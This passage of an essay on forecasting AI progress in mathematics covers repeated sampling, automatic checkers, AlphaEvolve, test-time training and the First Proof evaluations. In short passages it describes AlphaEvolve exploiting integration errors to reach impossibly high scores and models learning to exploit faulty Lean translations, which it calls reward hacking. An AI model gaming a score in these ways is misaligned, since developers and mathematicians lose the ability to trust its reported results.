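Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in repeated attempts by the small Pythia models at 128 competition problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. Averaged over all problems, it fell much more slowly, roughly as k^(−α) for some constant α. They proved that this happens when the density of problems whose single-attempt success rate p is near 0 behaves like p^(α−1),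 and, under mild conditions, only then. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is four times as many if α is 0.5 and about ten times as many if α is 0.3. Open problems probably include many with a tiny p, since people have already solved the ones they could.

This favours working through long lists. If 1,000 open problems each have p = 0.0001, then 1,000 attempts at each should solve about 95 of them, although any particular one has only a 9.5% chance. Meir and colleagues prove that when nobody knows which problems are hard, the way to solve the most is to make one attempt at each, drop those solved, and repeat. After several failed attempts, a problem is more likely to be hard, so the next attempt is usually more useful on a different one. Tao described the new style of work to Quanta Magazine as "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks", whereas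 mathematicians used to study one problem at a time. The length of the list should not raise a forecast for one named problem, such as P ≠ NP.

### Why the checker must be cheap and reliable

In the example, 30,000 attempts produce about three correct solutions. A referee reading one attempt a day would need 82 years to read them all, while a program checking one per second would finish in under nine hours.

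The checker must also make very few mistakes. If it accepts 1% of wrong solutions, it will let through about 300 of them as well as the three correct ones, and someone will have to tell them apart.

Without a checker, people often use majority voting, which takes the answer that a model gives most frequently. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) tested this on 500 competition problems that a small Llama model had tried 256 times each. The right answer appeared among the attempts for 88% of the problems but was the most common answer for only 45%. When the most common answer is wrong, more attempts make voting more likely to select it. Voting is even less useful for proofs, because two attempts rarely produce the same text.

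A fast checker matters less when each attempt has a high probability p of success. With p = 0.5, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time, and people can read five proofs. The unit distance disproof came from a single attempt, so nine mathematicians could check it by hand.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes a "law" that the more easily solutions to a task can be checked, the more easily developers can train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei expects this to happen within a few years. He counts a task as easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, a machine can check each solution in seconds and many solutions at once, the verdict closely tracks real quality, and a score can rank solutions from worse to better.

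The ranking property is easy to overlook. A computer can check a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number in a moment, but a random guess has almost no chance of being right, and the check doesn't show how close a wrong guess came. Because p can be close to zero even when checking is easy, we can't forecast a date from ease of checking without some estimate of p.

### When attempts resemble one another

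The formula assumes independent attempts. Suppose instead that the model's approach to a problem has a 1% chance of being sound. Each attempt succeeds 1% of the time if the approach is sound, and never otherwise. The average p is still 0.0001, but the chance that at least one of 30,000 attempts succeeds is only 1%, not 95%, because they all depend on the same approach. Bay and Yearick prove that when attempts share a hidden success rate like this, the independent formula gives an upper bound on the chance of success.

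They also found that repeated runs of one unchanged model are nearly independent. Across five sessions on the 500 problems, the model's success rate on each problem barely changed. For a forecaster, the more important source of correlation is uncertainty about p. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model's methods suit a problem at all can't put the chance of success above 1%, however many attempts the model makes.

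Varying the approach helps more than repeating it. In some experiments with Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, using a strong language model alone worked less well than occasionally replacing it with cheaper models, which generally produced worse but different ideas.

### AlphaEvolve: improving an object against a score

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves mathematical objects against a numerical score. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores what it produces. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

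1. It selects some of the better programs so far.
2. A language model writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
4. The high scorers become the starting points for the next round.

The language model itself never changes.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied this loop to 67 problems. For most, they asked for programs that search for a good object rather than write one down directly. Each program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

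One of the 67 problems concerns the sum of two random numbers drawn from the same probability density f between −1/4 and 1/4. The goal is to choose f so that the maximum of the sum's density is as low as possible. A flat f gives a maximum of 2. An f that piles up near one end in a particular way gives π/2, about 1.571, which people once conjectured to be the best possible. People later used numerical searches to reach 1.50992. AlphaEvolve searched among step functions, and its programs reached 1.5032 after its users told it about a method from the earlier literature.

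Anyone can verify the new record by computing the peak for that f, but no choice of f can show that a lower peak is impossible. The best proven lower limit is 1.28, so AlphaEvolve closed about 3% of the gap. Its result on the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping, is similar. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, and the proven upper limit is 868.

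According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), in an earlier trial on more than 50 open problems the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

People contributed a good deal to p in these experiments. One problem was to find a small difference basis, which is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 up to some n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the existing record until its users showed it code for a classical construction, and then it beat the record substantially. On another problem, telling it that a better construction existed was enough for it to find one. Georgiev and colleagues found that subject experts always got much better results than other users.

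The choice of score also matters. In their first experiment, Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve propose arbitrary functions and scored them by numerical integration. It always found a highly irregular function that exploited errors in the integration to get an impossibly high score. For a problem about touching cylinders, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of how many touched, because it registered small improvements.

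Georgiev and colleagues report that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve usually took at most a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that guided it best. The difference may arise because many of the 67 problems Georgiev and colleagues studied already had an obvious quantity to maximise or minimise. They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions already within reach of current mathematics, where finding the right combination of standard ideas would take people too long. They think it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea.

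### Searching for a proof

A proof checker usually returns only yes or no, so a proof with one fatal gap gets the same result as a page of nonsense. A search therefore can't use the checker's output as a score to improve a poor proof gradually.

Breaking the proof into lemmas restores some guidance. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, and each attempt at a lemma works one time in ten. The chance of getting all ten right on the first try is one in ten billion. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model retries only the failures, the whole proof takes about 100 lemma attempts on average. A person or a model still has to find the right ten lemmas, because Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful for the proof.

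Object search and proof search can work together. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search spaces with finitely many points for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve proposed a general construction. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that it works and derived a formula for its size, and a third system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof in Lean. All three steps succeeded in three dimensions, where the proof was long but fairly elementary. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof to formalise, so people checked it by hand.

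### Training the model

Training optimises the model itself. It raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, across a whole class of problems, and the trained model can then attempt new ones. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs some successes to learn from. If p = 0.0001, 64 attempts at a problem have a 0.6% chance of producing even one success, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. Developers need many problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

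Mathematics may be able to supply problems without limit. The undated essay *A prediction on AI and mathematics* argues that AI will surpass humans in pure mathematics before applied fields because pure mathematics allows "almost unlimited self-play", in which a system learns from problems it sets itself. The essay says it would be quite surprising if superhuman AI mathematicians took more than ten years to arrive. Automatic problem generation is also one of two ingredients in Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*.

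Researchers can also train a model on a single open problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) defines a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best known one. In each of 50 rounds, its method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts and adjusts the model towards the best of them. A run makes 25,600 attempts in all and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which can be the wrong goal. Suppose the record is 0.95. A model that always scores 0.9 never beats it. A model that scores 1 on one attempt in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages only 0.01, but it has a 99% chance of beating the record within 512 attempts. TTT-Discover therefore maximises log E[e^(βR)], where R is the score and β is a positive number. The larger β is, the more the best attempts count. In this example, the second model does better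 on this objective once β exceeds about 46.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared TTT-Discover with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, and with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. The table shows their results for the random-number problem and for Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that no difference between a member of one set and a member of the other occurs too often. Lower values are better in both columns.

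| Method | Minimum overlap | Random-number problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 |
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | 0.380965 | 1.50719 |
| TTT-Discover, 25,600 attempts | 0.380876 | 1.50287 |

Independent attempts beat AlphaEvolve's record on the overlap problem but did not match the best human result on the random-number problem. TTT-Discover set records on both, but fell short of AlphaEvolve on a third problem, a related inequality. Training on a single score can also make attempts more alike. *CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for curiosity and reports more varied programs than TTT-Discover's, though programs that look different may still use the same strategy.

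### Ground truth, canonical problems and landscapes

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (February 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham gives a broader version of the argument, distinguishing models trained on human judgement from models trained on feedback from the world. Human raters can reward only what they recognise as good, so a model that learns from them rarely goes beyond human expertise. A model can go further if it learns from whether a program runs faster or whether a proof is correct.

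The value of extra computation depends on which kind of training a model has had. One query to a model of the first kind returns roughly what an expert would think, and further queries on the same question add little. With a model of the second kind, Cunningham argues, it can be worth using billions of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) on a single problem if many people can use the solution. A large k is then worthwhile, at least for some problems.

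Cunningham also suggests, as a "galaxy-brain theory", that the world contains only a few dozen deep problems. On this theory, people solve an ordinary problem by translating it into one of these canonical problems and applying the best known method. Progress on a canonical problem then carries over to every problem that translates into it. In theoretical computer science, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths are canonical problems of this kind.

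The theory has a weakness as an account of mathematics in general. Translating a problem into another form helps only if there is a good method for solving the result. For example, a computer can in principle translate the question of whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a million characters into 3SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many small logical conditions at once. In that sense, every theorem with a reasonably short proof reduces to one canonical problem, but the resulting puzzle is enormous and hides whatever made the original statement approachable.

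In the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham asks when intelligence improves a search. He imagines each possible solution as a point in a landscape, with its height representing its quality. In a random landscape, heights are independent, so past attempts give no clue where to look next. After 25,600 attempts, the next one has a 1 in 25,601 chance of setting a record, however clever the searcher. In a rugged landscape, nearby points have similar heights, so it helps to search near good solutions, but a simple rule is enough for that. In a regular landscape, a deeper pattern connects distant points, and a searcher who understands it can predict the heights of unvisited points. Cunningham expects AI to make a large difference only in regular landscapes. In the formula, p for a random landscape is the share of candidates that work, and training cannot raise it.

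TTT-Discover did far better on the random-number problem than independent attempts by the same model, which suggests that the problem's landscape is not random. OpenEvolve, which builds on earlier programs but does not train the model, achieved about 40% of that gain. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from looking near good solutions, as in a rugged landscape. The comparison is rough because OpenEvolve's long prompts cut many of its attempts short. OpenEvolve also did worse than independent attempts on the overlap problem.

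The Jacobian counterexample is stronger evidence of a deeper pattern, because brute force could hardly have found it and there is no obvious way to score near misses so that a search could improve on them step by step. But nobody had shown beforehand that such a pattern existed, and forecasters face the same uncertainty about problems that are open today.

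## Whether training on checkable problems carries over to open problems and new theory

Developers train models on problems that a computer can mark. Forecasters mostly care about problems that nobody has solved. The argument that success on one leads to success on the other has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers can check proofs automatically.
2. Developers can generate enough training problems at suitable levels of difficulty.
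3. Skill gained on those problems transfers to open problems.
4. Therefore, important open problems will fall soon.

Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, gives a detailed version in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. Hilton has in mind a system that, given a problem, would return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours, as long as a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in about ten years. The precedent is board games and video games. A computer can score these games with little computation, and researchers needed relatively little effort to build AI that plays them better than any person.

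Hilton thinks reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics and automatic problem generation, given enough scale, could do the same for mathematics. The first would make premise 1 true, and the second premise 2.

### Checking the proof and the question

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. Experts can vet the statement of a famous theorem once, but training uses far more problems than they could read, so the problems have to be translated into Lean automatically.

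Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a faulty translation into Lean replaces "primes" with "whole numbers". The new statement has a one-line proof, so Lean accepts it and training rewards the model for it. If such errors are common, the model can learn to exploit them, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Hilton doubts that developers could avoid translation. Purely informal checking seems too weak to supervise superhuman work, and purely formal problems would miss mathematicians' sense of what is interesting.

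Automatic translation works well in some fields and poorly in others. *AIProver* (2026) tests it on 771 items of research mathematics. The best system scores 98.7% on the most lenient of three measures and 62.4% on the strictest. On the strictest measure, it scores 93% in number theory but 46% in a group of topics that includes foundations and complexity theory. A translation that passes every automatic test but has the wrong meaning is worse than one that fails outright, because the model learns from the error instead of just losing a training problem.

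A reader who replied to Hilton's essay thought developers might not need formal translation. The reader guessed that models earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad because AI had become better at checking informal proofs, and that this checking could keep improving along with the models. After all, human mathematicians have mostly worked this way. Hilton agreed that formalisation had probably not driven those results, but guessed that known answers or reference solutions had still mattered. These aren't available for problems harder than any that people have solved.

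There is little evidence yet on how reliable informal checking is at research level. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compares AI checkers' verdicts with those of expert referees on 16 proofs of research problems. The referees had found 13 of the proofs flawed, so a checker that rejected every proof would agree with them 81% of the time.

### Finding enough problems

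Training on a fixed set of human-made problems limits how much a model can improve, because textbooks and contests contain problems that people have already solved. Hilton argues that to become much better than people, a model must practise on problems whose solutions people could not produce, and something must still check its answers. Famous open problems are not enough by themselves, because a model that fails every attempt has no success to learn from.

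In chess or Go, a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. Mathematics has no such opponent, so a problem generator has to set the difficulty. According to Hilton, the problems must be varied enough to cover most of the mathematics people care about, and they must get harder in small steps. A computer can generate unlimited true statements about sums of large numbers, but practising on them would do little to prepare a program for the Riemann hypothesis.

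Premise 3 is easier to accept if the first of these demands is met. If the generated problems cover the mathematics people care about, an open problem is a harder example of a familiar kind of problem; otherwise, the model has to transfer its skill to a different class of problems.

Researchers' conjectures are one source of problems. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, collected conjectures from new mathematics preprints and used language models to remove those already settled. This left 1,924 from about 20 weeks, or roughly a hundred a week, which is plenty for a test but very few for training.

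Their work also shows that difficulty is hard to grade in advance. A language model scored how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The average score was 0.34 for conjectures with claimed proofs by later models and 0.26 for those the later models left unresolved, and the two groups' scores overlapped a lot. It would be hard to raise the difficulty in small steps with a generator that graded its own problems this poorly.

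Hilton thought that a shortage of suitable problems might slow progress for a while, but would not have bet on it. No slowdown was visible in 2026. But we can't conclude that developers have found a way to generate enough suitable problems, because they say little about how they train their models. Williamson (2026) writes in *AI and humanity's long conversation* that many details of the leading laboratories' later training stages are closely guarded secrets.

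### First Proof

The best controlled evidence on transfer comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not published. A model can't have memorised the answers, and referees know that a reasonably short proof exists. The project has run three batches of ten problems, in February, June and October 2026.

The February batch was an experiment and was not officially graded. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could enter, and entrants ran their own systems for a week. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. It believed that at least five of its proofs were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026). In *The Future of Math Research in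 the Age of AI*, the introduction to Kolda's guest post cites a report that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with people, which the rules forbade. The organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, the Harvard Mathematics Department reports. So February produced no reliable score, and the seven passes that Jin and colleagues reported fit the June batch instead.

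Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves for the June test in *First Proof Second Batch*. They asked contributors for problems that needed a non-standard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor recorded in advance how new and how difficult the solution was. In April, several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had half an hour for each problem and solved none of the ten.

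Four systems then worked on the problems for up to 24 hours without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks the results. Two or three expert referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it, and the editors gave it one of four grades:

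- essentially flawless
- minor revisions
- major revisions
- reject

The top two grades counted as a pass. An error was minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof had to receive at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this total combines all four systems and is not any one system's score. The best system was ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University. 王 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, gives it six out of ten, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports "six or seven".

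In October, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. About 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong answer now scored worse than no answer, and Anthropic's harness, Siege, left some problems unanswered (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. First Proof says each developer got two more right than in June. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

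| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Systems | Open entry | 4 | 5 |
| Solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ProofCouncil | – | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | – | 5 | 7 |
| Open-weight system | – | – | 0 |

The improvement since June is less certain than the table suggests. Both the problems and the marking changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches. The samples are also small. With only ten problems, a system whose true success rate was 80% in both months would typically get two scores that differed by one or two through chance alone. The high October scores themselves are much harder to attribute to chance.

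Performance on general benchmarks may not carry over to research proofs, where a small gap between models can become very large. In May, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. In October, every proof from the harness for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, contained major errors. Reviewers found the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of ten months earlier.

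Independent referees matter here too. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten June problems, but an AI verifier approved nine of the solutions and the tenth was only partial. First Proof had also published the human solutions by then.

### Why ability is uneven

In June the systems did best when a problem resembled published work. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. The proof had taken him about four years of intermittent work. For First Proof, he recast the question in terms of a different kind of map so that a model could not simply quote the published theorem. Three systems solved it, all by translating the published proof, and two of them kept his labels without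 citing the paper.

That is a real form of transfer, and human mathematicians rely on it too, but it depends on somebody having done the original work. 王 reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Nature that the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder and might just be further from the published literature.

But distance from the literature can't be the whole explanation. One of the June problems concerned von Neumann algebras, which are certain collections of infinite-dimensional matrices. The contributors' proof adapted a published argument about groups, yet no official system passed. Another problem concerned whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks for it, and one system solved it in a new way that impressed the referees.

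The time people needed for a problem was also a poor guide to how hard it was for AI systems. Larry Guth had spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress on it.

Wide reading didn't guarantee that a system would notice a useful connection either. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a question about weighted sums of random zeros and ones. Their main idea was to link it to a conjecture in combinatorics, which let them use a known partial result. ProofCouncil reached an equivalent of that conjecture without recognising it, so it missed the partial result. It still passed because it proved other cases, some of them apparently new.

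Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team looked at the problems that no system had solved. According to 王, Schmitt found that on some, the systems never had the one clever idea the human proof needed. On others, they had the right overall approach but could not complete the details. More attempts may help a system complete the details, but not find the missing idea.

### From unpublished answers to open problems

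First Proof uses problems that are known to have been solved, and its organisers choose ones with short proofs. An open conjecture, by contrast, may be false, or true with no short proof. Jenne and colleagues came closer to ordinary research by drawing 200 open conjectures at random, each from a different recent paper. OpenAI models made up to three passes at them, with notes on the previous failures provided for each new pass.

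| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Claimed proofs | Claimed counterexamples | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | 41% |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | 22% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | 18% |

The models claimed to settle 125 of the 200 conjectures, at a median cost of under two dollars per attempt. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed the claims and accepted 84% of them. No expert checked the mathematics, and a model may repeat its own mistakes as a reviewer. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

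Many of the claims were also less impressive than they sound. In the first two passes, a model judged about 60% of the accepted counterexamples to be "off-the-shelf", meaning that a specialist would routinely try them. One was a graph with a single point. Such an example may refute the conjecture as written but not as intended. Nine of the claimed proofs were of conjectures that later preprints had already settled, though three of those proofs included an independent argument.

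The last pass gives better evidence of transfer. Five of its six counterexamples needed a non-obvious change to known constructions, according to the model's review. Seven of its 11 proofs built on the earlier failed attempts.

In OpenAI's October release, which covered better-known problems, the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems, or 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6% of all the problems it tried. This low success rate across a very wide range of mathematics matches the pattern Litt had described when he said that the best autonomous work came from running through whole lists of problems.

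Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Gowers had already written in August that models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well", as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

An AI's apparent solution to an open problem can also turn out to be one it found in the literature. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A literature search couldn't produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or VP ≠ VNP, because nobody had proved either.

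So the conclusion of the argument has already come true for several important problems. This supports premise 3, but it doesn't show that the problems were solved for the reason the argument gives. Hilton wrote that automatic problem generation and formal translation did not seem especially responsible for the abilities of models at that time. Experts also spent months guiding the work on the Riemann proof, so the result doesn't come only from a trained skill carrying over. And a success rate of 6% on a long list is little help in predicting when any particular remaining problem will be solved.

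### Theory-building has no checker

All the tests so far start with a question that somebody has already asked. The argument from checking is weakest for theory-building, which means inventing definitions, concepts and questions. In the early nineteenth century, Évariste Galois studied how the roots of a polynomial can be exchanged, to explain why some equations have no solution by formula. This led to the concept of a group, which mathematicians now use in most of their subject. No program could have marked the concept as correct when Galois introduced it, because a definition isn't true or false and its value depends on what people later do with it.

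Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure this ability in AI. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise treats theory-building as separate from problem-solving and at least as important. He adds that AI's success depends on theories that people have reworked over centuries into a standard form, since models learn from the result. On this view, a model could be excellent at using the theories it was trained on but poor at producing new ones.

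Jenne and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence. They counted the definitions that models introduced for themselves in 410 responses and found none in 340 of them (83%). In the first pass, the model had instructions not to "invent definitions", presumably to stop it from making up sources and terms, which could have lowered the count. But the printed instructions for the second pass contain no such ban, and the share of responses without new definitions was even higher in the later passes, at 86% and 90%. A model trying to settle one conjecture may have little reason to define anything new, so these counts reflect models' usual behavior more than their ability.

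Sceptics have proposed a stricter test, in which mathematicians would have to start taking many original concepts directly from models' work, find them interesting and build further theory on them. The test requires many concepts because a few good ones picked from an enormous output would not show that a model can produce them regularly. They must also be original, since a model can easily recombine definitions it has read. Far fewer results would pass this test than would count as proving something new, because a proof of almost any unproved statement is new.

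### Could a computer reward good concepts?

One reply is that concepts can be checked indirectly. A good concept makes many later proofs shorter, and a program can measure length. Let ℓ(T) be the length of the shortest known proof of a theorem T, and ℓ(T | c) its length once a concept c is available. Let ℓ(c) be the length of the definition of c together with the basic facts about it. The reward for c would then be

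reward(c) = Σ [ℓ(T) − ℓ(T | c)] − ℓ(c), summed over a list of theorems T

Suppose a definition and its basic facts take 500 lines and shorten each proof from 300 lines to 200. The shorter proofs make up for those 500 lines after five theorems, and over 50 theorems they save a net 4,500 lines.

AI agents can already shorten proofs when a program scores each version. In *Par for the Proof* (2026), they shortened 60 Lean proofs, reducing the measured length of one from 931 to 127 for about three dollars. But the program scores each proof separately, so a concept that would help with many proofs earns no extra credit. Claude shortened the Riemann code by a much larger factor, more than 200, but we can't tell from the line count alone whether this took better concepts or just the removal of repetition.

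A reward for brevity would still miss much of what makes a theory good, and it would favour convenient abbreviations that explain nothing. If the list of theorems contains only today's questions, the reward also can't credit a concept for leading to better ones. Tao warns more generally about Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even so, an imperfect reward may produce some useful concepts, and people could select the best.

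### Could AI manage without new theory?

Another reply is that important problems may not need new theory. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* sorts some of the year's results into two kinds, neither of which requires new theory: examples that AI found by searching, such as the Jacobian counterexample, and new uses of known techniques, such as the unit distance disproof.

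Mathematicians have also been wrong about what a solution would need. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions simply enough. Leech and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's October papers gives a negative answer without such a definition. The paper relies on two other new results from the same release.

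This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can't make major discoveries until it can build theories, but a weaker basis for forecasting progress on the problems that remain. If AI first solves the problems that can be solved with existing theory, more and more of those left will require new theory. Nobody knows how many of today's famous problems do.

### Has AI built a theory yet?

No result from 2026 is a clear case of theory-building, but a few come close. In Williamson's own work, AlphaEvolve searched for large hypercubes (higher-dimensional cubes) inside a network whose points are all the ways of ordering n objects. Overnight, it found a program that worked very well. Williamson and his colleagues then spent several days working out what the program was doing, and turned the pattern it had found into a natural general construction that others could use.

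OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function is a stronger candidate. It proves that the function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas earlier results excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region. The proof relies on a new sieve developed in the paper, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain ones are removed. Leech and colleagues note that four other papers in the release cite the result and that follow-up work has begun. Other researchers are therefore starting to build on it, as they would on a useful theory. But the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, and a commentator quoted by Leech and colleagues rated its originality as "nothing much".

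The Riemann proof may be the best example of AI producing new theory, or it may not be an example at all. Its first version took about 17 million lines of code, so it may well contain concepts that mathematicians will want to keep. But it could also show that a machine can do without such concepts, because it can handle arguments far too long for a person to follow. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying in November, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

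De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would not call the AI's Riemann argument a proof, because they define a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Their definition doesn't make the theorem any less certain. But a forecast of theory-building would have to include this shared understanding and insight, and for the Riemann proof the work of reaching them has barely started.

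## Search costs and diminishing returns

AI could keep getting better at mathematics and still stall before it can solve the hardest problems. Each extra idea a proof needs multiplies the number of routes a solver may have to try, so a slightly harder problem can require much more ability. Timothy Gowers explains this in terms of hints, and two researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, make a similar point using apples on a tree.

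### Difficulty measured in hints

In his part of the remarks by Alon and colleagues on the unit distance disproof, Gowers writes that his group at Cambridge had been asking what makes a mathematical problem difficult. Its informal answer is "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. By analogy, the difficulty of a proof is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it.

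A hint is a suggestion such as "look for a counterexample". Gowers imagines a book that gives each hint a code, with the shortest codes for the hints that mathematicians need most often. "Look for a counterexample" might take a single bit, which distinguishes it from "look for a proof". But a hint should count for more bits when it is surprising. Gowers had thought a little about the unit distance problem and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. Someone who gave the conjecture, say, a 5% chance of being false would gain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits, from the hint.

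An expert who lacks a hint can always try every possible one. There are 2ᵏ sequences of k bits, so each additional bit doubles the search. Gowers therefore suggests measuring difficulty by something like 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time an expert needs to rebuild the proof from the hints. In an invented example, an expert needs 5,000 hours with no hints, 100 hours with ten bits of hints and 10 hours with fifteen bits, and each guess takes an hour. The totals are 5,001, 1,124 and 32,778 hours, so guessing ten bits and working out the rest is the fastest of the three. Gowers adds that the measure leaves out the time spent exploring the tree of possible hints.

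Good judgement reduces the number of paths a solver has to search. If a proof takes six steps and a solver sees ten plausible options at each, there are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible paths. A second solver, whose judgement narrows each step to three options that always include the right one, has only 3⁶, or 729. With a thousand times as much computation, the first solver can manage three more steps and the second can manage six.

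The illustration assumes that the solver learns nothing until the end. If the first solver could tell after each step whether it was still on the right path, it would need at most 60 tries instead of a million. Lean can't supply that signal. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) quotes an interview in which Tao said that AI tools had been really bad at making partial progress or finding intermediate stages to aim for.

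For the unit distance disproof, Gowers thinks the hints would be fairly short. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is in effect to generalise Erdős's grid. Will Sawin suggested a third, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes involved bounded in size, but doubted that it would reduce the rest to an exercise. Many of the remaining ideas were already in the literature, though, so an expert would need no hint for them, or only a hint to look them up.

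Gowers contrasted this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem, about how few different distances n points can have between them. Their proof used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. Gowers guessed that an expert would need quite a bit more help to find it, though he admitted he was "speculating wildly".

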